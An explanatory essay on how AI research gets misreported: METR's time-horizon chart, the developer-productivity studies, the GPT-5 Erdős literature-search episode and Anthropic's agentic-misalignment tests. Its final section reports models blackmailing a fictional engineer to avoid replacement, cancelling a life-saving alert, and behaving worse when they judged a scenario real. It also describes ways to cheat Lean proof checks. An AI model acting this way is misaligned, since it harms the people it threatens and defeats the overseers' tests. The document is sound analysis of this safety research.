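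The intervals were wide because METR was running out of tasks hard enough for the best models. In January, METR released a larger set of tasks (METR, 2026), which reduced the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval from more than four times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But the set still had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them.

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its analysis. METR (2026) later explained that its fitting method penalized steep curves, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task, so their horizons were overestimated. The correction reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 14 hours 30 minutes to just under 12 hours.

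METR then tried other reasonable ways of fitting the curve, and most of them reduced the figures further. In one test, METR took the few tasks under 15 minutes (measured by how long they take people) that Opus 4.6 had failed and counted them all as successes. The model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. The method assumes that a capable model will almost always succeed at very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, which lengthens the estimated horizon.

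So a headline that one company's model can do "12-hour tasks" and a rival's only "9-hour tasks" may reflect a choice of curve. The growth rate is much more reliable. If METR had overestimated every task's length by a factor of two, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might affect the growth rate too.

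But equal growth on the chart may not mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth on the chart came as models passed through that easier range.

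### The November 2026 figures

In METR's latest results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that time horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with just over threefold at the old rate of doubling every seven months. Anyone who still quotes the seven-month figure as current is understating recent progress.

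If the new rate continued, the best models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, around September 2027. Kwa and colleagues had projected a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. But the new figures come from a different set of tasks, and Kwa warns against reading much into horizons that long. Most month-long projects involve working with other people, which none of the tasks in METR's earlier sets tested.

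The coverage again left out some conditions. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) acknowledged in the headline that AI still falls short on judgement, but did not mention that the tasks were largely software or that the success rate was only 50%. Faisal took the figure of about a work week from another news outlet, The Information, but a 27-hour horizon is well short of a 40-hour week.

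Faisal and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also both give the doubling time in METR's original chart as four months. The original figure was seven months, although Kwa and colleagues said growth might have sped up since 2024. A reader of either article would think the pace had hardly changed.

The articles did report another important result, that models are weaker at work requiring judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models are improving here too. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below" it.

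### Objections to the measure itself

Some critics think the chart is a poor measure of AI progress even when people read it correctly. *how to game the metr plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that METR had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range the best models fell in during 2025. The task topics were public, so a company could raise its score by training a model on those topics, perhaps without meaning to. A commenter replied that noisy measurements of the latest models do not overturn a six-year trend.

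METR has partly checked for this problem by leaving out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total. Most models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from almost 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the model is just good at the kind of optimisation problem those tasks contain. The result is reassuring about leaked tasks, but the check would not detect whether a company had read the list of topics and trained on similar problems.

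Another objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while real work is often vague and depends on other people. Transformer notes in its critique that no model scored above 30% on the messiest half of the tasks. Kwa and colleagues had reported that models did worse on messier tasks but improved similarly over time on messy and tidy ones. This is evidence against the view that progress is confined to tidy tasks, but it does not make the horizon a good estimate of what a model can do in an office, and METR does not present it as one. METR later found that AI performed substantially worse when its work was judged as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

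Kwa also admits that it is hard to build an automatic test that doesn't overstate models' abilities, because AI companies can train models on any task that a computer can mark. He cites an OpenAI test of freelance software jobs, in which models were no less likely to succeed at expensive jobs than at cheap ones. If price is a rough guide to how long a job takes, METR's results suggest that the models should have succeeded less often at the expensive jobs. Kwa says he still doesn't know why they didn't.

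Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's chart with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, he found that horizons extrapolated from the chart were 33 times as long as those OpenAI had measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI itself has said that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones. But METR had not measured the horizons Naam used. Other people had estimated them from a separate index of AI ability, so his numbers are a better argument against those extrapolations than against METR's measurements.

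### Sixteen programmers, slower with AI

The July 2025 study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), instead tested whether AI helps skilled people work faster. The researchers recruited 16 experienced contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and the researchers used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI on each one.

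The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, most worked in Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, using Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had reduced that time by 20%, but AI had actually increased it by 19%. A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers thought it had taken about 80. Economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine learning specialists 38%.

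The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so AI may have slowed these developers only slightly or a great deal. The evidence that they misjudged AI's effect on their speed is harder to dismiss, and it is a good reason to distrust surveys in which programmers estimate how much time AI saves them.

The researchers looked at 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, found evidence for five, and concluded that many of the causes were specific to the setting. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers already knew the projects very well. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before.

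Becker and colleagues stated plainly that their study did not show that AI was useless in other realistic kinds of work, or that future models would fail to speed up these same developers. They thought that even the existing models might have saved time with better instructions or specialised training. A headline such as "AI makes programmers slower" leaves out all of this and the date of the tools.

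### Why the follow-up could not settle the question

METR began a second study in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, including 10 from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that it considered the data too unreliable to show how much AI was helping.

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do a randomly chosen half of their tasks without it. One participant said that doing too much without AI was "like trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to accept this requirement.

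Developers who did take part could choose which tasks to submit, and 30% to 50% of them said they were holding some back. Suppose AI would save a developer a huge amount of time on three of her ten tasks. If she keeps those three out of the study to be sure of using AI on them, the researchers measure its effect only on the seven where it helps less. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to work without AI, and others lost track of their hours because they did something else while the AI worked.

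The raw results were:

| | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First study, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, 10 original developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

These results are easy to misquote in either direction. METR uses a minus sign for time saved, and it wrote that the original developers had "a speedup of -18%". Someone reading quickly could take that to mean a slowdown and conclude that the second study had confirmed the first. METR's report also opens by restating the earlier result, rounded to a 20% slowdown, which a reader could mistake for the new finding.

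Announcing that AI now makes programmers 18% faster would be a mistake too, even though it reads the sign correctly. That figure comes from only 10 people, and the estimate for the much larger group of new developers was just 4%. Both intervals include the possibility of no effect. The real gain could also be well above 18%, because the tasks and people missing from the study were probably those that AI helps most. METR thought it likely that AI was helping developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but it based this partly on conversations with developers and called the data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

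Outsiders cannot check most of the newer evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Newsroom America reported its conclusion as a possible doubling of the pace of AI progress there. METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment also concerns the pace of a whole company's research, not the time one programmer needs to fix a bug.

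### How both results can be true

The two 2025 studies overlapped in time and in the models they used, but they had little else in common:

| | Time horizon | Developer study |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | AI models on their own | Developers, with or without AI |
| Tasks | Self-contained, with clear instructions | Real jobs in large projects |
| People in the comparison | Skilled, but new to the task | Regular contributors to the project |
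| How researchers judged the work | Automatic scoring | Usually review by another developer |

The third row probably accounts for much of the apparent conflict. Kwa and colleagues also tried a few real jobs from METR's own software and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. AI performed about as well as METR would expect from the contractors' times, and worse than it would expect from the maintainers' times.

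If the same ratio held for the open-source projects, a job that took one of Becker's developers two hours would take a contractor 10 to 36 hours. The best models of March 2025 had a time horizon of about an hour. That would explain why they struggled with such jobs and why the developers lost time checking and correcting their work. This is only a rough explanation, because the ratio comes from a small sample of one organisation's code. But the same model could easily have impressed a newcomer to the project and slowed down a developer who had written much of its code.

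## A literature search announced as solved mathematics

In October 2025, an OpenAI executive posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved mathematical problems. The model had found papers in which mathematicians had already solved them, and the executive soon deleted the post. At least one commentator treated the episode as a sign that AI progress was faltering, but seven months later another OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture from 1946.

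### What "open" meant

The problems come from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. He posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, often with a cash prize for the first solution. Some are central to their fields, while others are so obscure that hardly anyone has worked on them. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the English mathematician Thomas Bloom launched a website in 2023 to track them. By October 2025 it covered about 1,100 problems.

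Bloom marked a problem "open" if he did not know of a published solution. One might well exist, because Erdős's problems and their solutions are scattered across decades of papers. Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, a paper by OpenAI staff and outside scientists. As a graduate student, Mehtaab Sawhney spent some time on one of the problems before he found that a paper vaguely titled "On a problem of P. Erdős" had already solved it.

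### The post and the reply

Sawhney, by then a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing Bloom's website one evening that October, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*. Given a screenshot of the web page, GPT-5 Pro found a published solution to problem 339 on its first attempt. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then had GPT-5 search the internet for solutions to every problem marked "open".

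According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sellke posted on X that GPT-5 had identified solutions to ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", which had been "open for decades".

"Found solutions" can mean either solving problems or locating published solutions, but "previously unsolved" is false. Sellke had described the problems' status on a website, and Weil turned this into a claim that mathematicians had been unable to solve them.

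Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained what "open" meant. Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, called it "embarrassing". Weil took the post down, and OpenAI staff who had amplified it apologised, according to Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*

The Decoder, an AI news site, also criticised Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI for using the phrase "found solutions" even though he knew what GPT-5 had contributed. But it misquoted Bloom's reply as "a dramatic misinterpretation". This wording implies that people had misunderstood the result, when Bloom was objecting to how OpenAI had described it.

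### Finding a proof and producing one

GPT-5's search was useful. Bloom himself said it was impressive enough that there was "no need to describe it as something it's not". Some of the solutions were hard for people to find:

- The paper that solved problem 515 proves something more general, in different vocabulary, and mentions neither Erdős nor his problem.
- The solution to problem 1043 is in a side comment in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German. GPT-5 translated and explained the German proofs so that the researchers could check them.
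- For problem 750, GPT-5 found a partial result on a slightly different question and supplied the short argument that connects the two.

A model can produce a proof only by constructing a valid argument that it has not seen, whereas finding one requires it to recognise that a paper answers the question. Problem 750 required a little of both, but finding ten papers is very weak evidence that a model could have written them.

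It can be hard to tell whether a model has solved a problem or found a published solution. Bubeck and colleagues include a cautionary example from two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, who gave GPT-5 a question that had interested them for years. After several wrong arguments, it produced an elegant proof. They then learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had published the same proof nearly three years earlier. GPT-5 had apparently reproduced it without naming the source, but GPT-5 Pro found Alon's paper when asked in a new conversation.

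Testing models on problems whose solutions nobody has published can separate the two abilities. The First Proof project does this with problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but kept private. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that four AI systems attempted ten such problems in the project's second round, and expert referees passed at least one answer to seven of them.

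### How OpenAI described the work a month later

Bubeck and colleagues, including Weil, published their paper on 20 November 2025. They describe the ten results as "previously published solutions" and put them in a chapter on literature search. They also explain what "open" means on Bloom's website and report that GPT-5 sometimes overstated partial progress it had found. The paper would not mislead readers as Weil's post did.

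The same paper reports a smaller but real contribution to new mathematics. In Problem 848, Erdős asked how large a set of whole numbers can be if multiplying any two members and adding one always gives a multiple of a square, such as 4 or 9. Sawhney and Sellke gave GPT-5 a first observation and a suggestion from two commenters on Bloom's website. GPT-5 came up with the key idea but made numerous errors in carrying it out, and Sawhney and Sellke completed the proof. They describe GPT-5's step as "sandwiched between two layers of human mathematics".

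### The correction as an argument against AI

By then, the correction had become an argument about AI progress in general. In *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) wrote that OpenAI's path to super-intelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier", citing the episode as the latest sign. The researchers had asked GPT-5 to search the internet, and it gave them references. It was Weil who presented the solutions as new, but Olson wrote that GPT-5 had "regurgitated" answers from the internet "as its own".

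The episode showed that OpenAI had no evidence for Weil's claim. Nobody had asked GPT-5 to prove anything, so the episode didn't test what it could prove. Anyone who concluded from it that AI was incapable of new mathematics was, like Weil, reading too much into a literature search, and AI soon did produce new mathematics.

### The first Erdős problems solved by AI

In December 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price began giving Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning, Barreto announced that the model had solved problem 333, which he believed was the first Erdős problem solved by an AI alone. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, said it was the second time this had happened to him, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

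Their next attempt succeeded. Problem 728 is about factorials (*n*! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n*). It asks how far *a* + *b* can exceed *n* if *a*!*b*! divides *n*!(*a* + *b* − *n*)! exactly. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, describes how people on Bloom's website checked the claim:

1. On 4 January 2026, Barreto announced a proof. GPT-5.2 Pro had written the argument, and Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, had turned it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.
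2. The problem's wording was vague, and without limits on *a* and *b* it has easy answers. The site's users agreed on what Erdős had probably meant and decided that Barreto had only a partial result.
3. Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to adapt its argument to the agreed version, and Aristotle produced a new Lean proof on 6 January.
4. Some users thought a human had supplied a mathematical idea. Barreto explained that nobody had, and the mathematician Terence Tao vouched for this.
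5. A user called KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, looked for one and found nothing.

The AI systems had proved that the excess can be as large as any chosen multiple of log *n*, for infinitely many *n*. This was the first Erdős problem that the site's users accepted as fully solved by AI alone. The proof is new but not very original. Carl Pomerance, who had worked on similar questions, found that he could get a comparable result by extending his own earlier method. Barreto himself stresses that the AI's argument closely follows previous work.

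Some later claims failed the same checks. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle found a correct answer to problem 397, but the problem was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese contest. Tao called GPT-5.2 Pro's answer to problem 281 "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Others then found that older theorems already settled the problem, though Tao considered the AI's proof "rather different" from earlier ones.

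The fullest account of successes and failures from this period is by Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. In December 2025, their team, led by Google DeepMind, ran an AI research agent on all 700 problems then marked "open". The agent's own checker kept 212 answers as possibly correct, and mathematicians were able to grade 200 of them:

| Result | Answers |
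|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but not an answer to the question Erdős meant | 50 |
| Correct, but already in the literature | 8 |
| Correct and apparently new | 5 |

The count of five had been as high as nine before the team searched the literature thoroughly, and Quanta Magazine later gave it as four. The team's experts thought none of the five was worth a research paper on its own. An announcement that AI had "correctly answered 63 open problems" could have been defended word by word, but it would have been about as misleading as Weil's.

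### From obscure problems to famous ones

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which proposes a limit on how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians believed the conjecture was right, but the model used tools from a distant branch of mathematics to find arrangements that exceed the limit.

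This time, OpenAI published comments by nine mathematicians alongside the proof. *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026) notes that Bloom was one of them. Another, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the Annals of Mathematics, a leading journal, and that no earlier AI-generated proof had "come close". Six months earlier, Gowers had written in OpenAI's paper on GPT-5 that a language model was not yet likely to have the main idea for solving a difficult problem. Both assessments were fair when he made them, so anyone who quotes the first one now needs to include its date.

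More results followed quickly. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample, found with the company's Claude Fable 5, to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. On 1 August, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that all ten came with Lean proofs. In October, OpenAI announced another 372 results that solved open problems or made substantial progress on them, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

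On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported that he had found it with Claude, in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

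Solving famous problems does not mean AI can solve any problem it is given. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 of the most interesting Erdős problems still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, so a model that found a correct argument but could not formalise it got no credit. These results are useful for comparing models under equal conditions, but models might solve more with a larger budget or human help.

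### What a computer check can establish

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from definitions, axioms and earlier steps. This check matters most for proofs too long to read, such as Alpöge's.

An AI could cheat the check by redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true, or by using the command "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof. To prevent this, Adamczewski and Bloom used a program called Comparator. It requires the statement and its definitions to match a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

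Formal checking can also catch errors that people miss. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a gap in a proof that ChatGPT had drafted. Aristotle repaired the gap while translating the proof into Lean. The mathematicians noticed only afterwards, and had to translate the Lean version back into ordinary mathematics to find out what had changed.

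Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the problem Erdős intended, whether someone solved that problem in 1977, or how much a person helped with the proof. A Lean proof of problem 397 is just as valid if the problem comes from a school contest.

### What a good announcement contains

An announcement that AI has solved a problem should give the exact statement proved, since a small change in wording can make a hard problem easy. It should also describe the search for earlier solutions. After GPT-5 succeeded in October 2025 at the literature search that Weil misdescribed, Bloom, Tao and others began posting the results of AI searches that found no earlier solution. A failed search makes an earlier solution less likely but doesn't prove that the result is new.

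Readers also need to know what people contributed. For problem 848, people supplied the starting point and finished the proof. For problem 728, they chose the problem, clarified its meaning and ran the software. OpenAI said a single AI agent had produced almost all of its 372 results from a single prompt, which is much more informative than saying AI "helped".

The proof should be public, preferably in Lean with a readable explanation. If the announcement is also meant to show how capable a model is, it should include the cost and the number of failed attempts. Tao has complained that "successes are announced and failures are not", and a database of attempts on Erdős problems in early 2026 put the success rate at 1% to 2%. Someone deciding whether to use the model needs to know how often it succeeds, even though failed attempts don't make a correct proof any less correct.

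GPT-5 had not proved anything. Weil could have written that it had found published solutions to ten Erdős problems that a website listed as open.

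## Safety experiments reported as real conduct: blackmail and simulated nuclear war

In May 2025, Anthropic reported that in a safety test, its new model, Claude Opus 4, often tried to blackmail a fictional engineer who was about to replace it. The company and the emails in the test were also invented. Some news outlets wrongly reported in headlines that the model would blackmail their readers. Critics argued that the researchers had forced the result. They were right about how artificial the test was, but wrong to dismiss it.

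### The 84% in the system card

Anthropic described the test in the system card for Claude Opus 4. The researchers asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that the company would soon replace the model with a new AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The researchers also used the system prompt, a set of standing instructions, to tell the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

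The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new system was more capable and shared the model's values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values.

According to the same passage, Opus 4 strongly preferred ethical ways of staying in service, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The researchers therefore built an artificial scenario in which its only options were blackmail or accepting its replacement.

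Elsewhere, the card describes such extreme actions as "rare and difficult to elicit" in the final model, though more common than in earlier ones. This is consistent with the 84% figure because an action can be rare across all of a developer's tests but common in the one scenario built to produce it.

### Sixteen models, with and without a motive

In June 2025, Anthropic published a longer report on "agentic misalignment", its term for when a model working on its own chooses a harmful action that nobody asked for. This time the researchers tested 16 models from developers including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

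In the main scenario, the model plays Alex, an AI system that oversees email at a fictional company called Summit Bridge. Its instructions are to serve American interests. It then reads that the company is adopting a more global outlook and that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is about to replace Alex with a system that shares this outlook. It also learns from other emails that Kyle is having an affair.

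The researchers also closed off the obvious alternatives, though they did not tell the models to blackmail anyone. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him.

In the full results, nine of the 16 models blackmailed Kyle in 79% to 96% of runs, three did so in 51% to 67%, and four in 15% or fewer. Llama 4 Maverick, from Meta, never did so with this prompt, but did in 12% of runs after a small addition to it. A chart near the top of the report shows five models, all from the highest group, so anyone who looked only at that chart would think that all the leading models blackmailed at such high rates.

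The researchers then removed the possible motives. In one version, the model had no assigned goal and the new system had the same priorities as the old one, so only the threat of replacement remained. In the control version, the emails also made clear that nobody would replace the model. The rates for eight of the models were:

| | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
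| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across all 16 models, the average blackmail rate fell from 62% in the first version to 33% in the second. GPT-4.1's rate fell to zero when it had no goal to defend, while Opus 4's changed much less. So no single figure can describe how often "AI" blackmails people, even within this one fictional company.

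In the control version, no model blackmailed Kyle, even though the emails about his affair were still there. This is good evidence that the threats and conflicting goals caused the blackmail, but weaker evidence that blackmail never happens without them. If the researchers ran the control 100 times per model, as they did the other versions, a model that never blackmailed Kyle could still have a true blackmail rate of up to about 3%.

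### When Claude wrote that the situation was real

A model might behave differently if it recognises a test, so the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to work out, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or in real use. They did not repeat this with the other 15 models.

Opus 4 wrote that it was in a test in 324 of 500 runs (64.8%) and that the situation was real in 107 (21.4%). In the remaining runs, its output did not clearly state either. It blackmailed in 59 of the 107 runs where it wrote that the situation was real (55.1%), and in 21 of the 324 where it wrote that it was in a test (6.5%).

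Anthropic concluded that its tests might be underestimating the problem. That is possible, but the researchers did not control the model's conclusion. The prompt was the same each time, so something else must have differed between runs, and it may have affected both what the model concluded and whether it blackmailed. Anthropic also acknowledges that a model's written reasoning may leave out what led to its answer.

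The 55.1% blackmail rate is also not an estimate of how often a deployed Claude model would blackmail a user. Opus 4 called the situation real in the runs behind that figure, but those runs used the same invented emails as the others and closed off the same alternatives. The result is still a good reason not to assume that models behave worse in tests than in real use.

### From a test to "you"

The day after Anthropic released Opus 4, Shibu (2025) wrote in the Entrepreneur article *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You* that the model "will likely resort to blackmail" if it detects plans to take it offline. The article mentions a test scenario below the headline. But the headline replaces the scenario's fictional engineer with the reader and omits the engineer's affair, which was the only thing the model could use as blackmail.

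The headline of PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* gives the rate as "84% of rollouts". The quotation is accurate, but researchers use "rollout" to mean a single run of a test. In ordinary English it means a product launch, so a reader could easily think that Claude had blackmailed people at 84% of the companies that installed it.

The same headline quotes an outside safety researcher as saying that the model "engages in strategic deception" more than any other they had studied. According to the system card, that finding came from Apollo Research's tests of an early, unreleased version of Opus 4, but the headline applies it to the product people could buy. Anthropic says the early version was far too willing to follow harmful instructions, a problem it largely fixed before release. It did not run Apollo's tests on the final model, but believes, based on different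 tests, that this model was roughly in line with others.

Other writers were more careful. Fortune (2025) reported in May that the scenario left the model "only two real options". In June, Fortune (2025) quoted Anthropic's warning that real deployments usually offer more alternatives, and the programmer Simon Willison quoted the company's caveats at length on his blog. The conditions were easy to find, so a writer who left them out is responsible for the omission.

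David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Donald Trump's White House on AI, misread the study in the opposite way when he attacked it in Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*. He said that the researchers "had to iterate on the prompt over 200 times" to get a headline-grabbing result, and that blackmail was "the only logical result" of the setup. He concluded that the AI was not scheming. Someone who trusted this account would think that the researchers had, in effect, told the model to commit blackmail.

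### What a contrived test can show

The critics have a strong case against treating the percentages as forecasts. Anthropic confirms that it repeatedly revised the prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 more likely to misbehave, so the resulting rates do not measure typical behaviour. The main text of its report does not give the number of revisions.

The scenario was unnatural in other ways too. The replacement and the affair appeared right next to each other in the emails, whereas thousands of dull messages might separate them in a real inbox. Anthropic compares this to Chekhov's gun, the principle that a gun on stage in the first act must go off later. A model trained on many stories might use the affair just because that is how stories work. When the researchers asked Opus 4 whether it was in a test, it usually wrote that it was.

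However, Sacks was wrong that blackmail was the only logical result. The models could always accept the replacement, and some usually did. GPT-4o accepted it or did something other than blackmail in 85 of 100 runs of the main scenario, and Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed anyone in it. The models would not have differed so much if the prompt had left them no choice.

The researchers tuned the prompts only on the two Claude models, yet models from other companies blackmailed at similar rates. That would be surprising if the result came only from 200 attempts to trick Claude.

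The best defence of such tests is that they look for failures that ordinary use would reveal only after someone had been harmed. They can show that a failure is possible even if the test conditions would never occur in ordinary use. These experiments showed that a model can still resort to blackmail in some circumstances despite its safety training. When the researchers added an instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage, Opus 4 still resorted to blackmail in 37% of runs, down from 96% without the instruction.

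The Next Web (2026) argues convincingly that the harm is the same even if the model was only playing a part, as some critics say. If an AI system with access to a real mailbox sends a threat, it makes little difference to the recipient whether the system was continuing a story.

The defence is weaker for the most extreme version of the test, in which Kyle is trapped in a server room without enough oxygen and the model can cancel the alert that would bring help. Seven of the ten models with published results cancelled it in more than half of their runs. Anthropic itself calls the scenario "extremely contrived". The result is still evidence against these models having a firm rule against killing, but it is of little use to a company deciding whether to let an AI sort its email.

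### How often it would happen in use

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing whether a model can choose blackmail with how often it does so in tests and in real use. The experiments showed that several models could choose blackmail without anyone asking for it. The rate in tests ranged from 0% to 96%, depending on the model and the prompt. The experiments did not measure how often this happens in real use, which is the question most people care about.

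How often a model blackmails someone in real use is roughly the share of tasks in which a situation like the one tested arises, multiplied by the share of those situations in which the model resorts to blackmail. The test estimates only the second share, under the worst conditions the researchers could devise.

Suppose people give a model a billion tasks, and 100 of them, or one in ten million, create a real motive and an opportunity for blackmail. At the system card's rate of 84%, the model would blackmail someone in 84 of them. But if real situations nearly always offer a better way out, the rate might be only 1%, or one case. Apart from the 84%, these numbers are invented, since nobody has published real ones. The example shows how a behaviour can be too rare for an ordinary user to worry about and still happen to somebody.

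In its June 2025 report, Anthropic said it knew of no real case of agentic misalignment, in its own models or anyone else's. This is only limited evidence against the headlines, because most people in 2025 used AI only through chat windows, where a model could not search a mailbox or send anything. Someone blackmailed over an affair would also have a reason not to report it.

### Anthropic's explanation a year later

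In *Teaching Claude Why*, published by Anthropic in May 2026, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues examined why the company's models had behaved this way. They considered whether training had accidentally rewarded bad behaviour, and concluded that the main problem was how few safety training examples showed the model using tools such as email to act on its own. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned earlier from enormous amounts of text.

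That text includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI. On this theory, Claude treated the emails as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude, perhaps because other names were less closely associated with its safety training.

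The researchers tested the theory by training models on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on new stories in which AI systems behave well. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. This is decent evidence that stories affect the behaviour. It does not prove that science fiction caused the original problem, because training can reduce a behaviour that had a different cause.

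According to Heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, the company gave a simpler explanation on X, saying it believed the original cause was internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival. The post left out the gap in Anthropic's own training, so someone who read only the post would mostly blame writers and overlook the company's share of responsibility.

The shorter account, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has had a perfect score on the test, meaning it never resorted to blackmail. Reporting this result, The Next Web said that Anthropic had eliminated the behaviour from its products. A perfect score on one test is not enough to show that, for two reasons.

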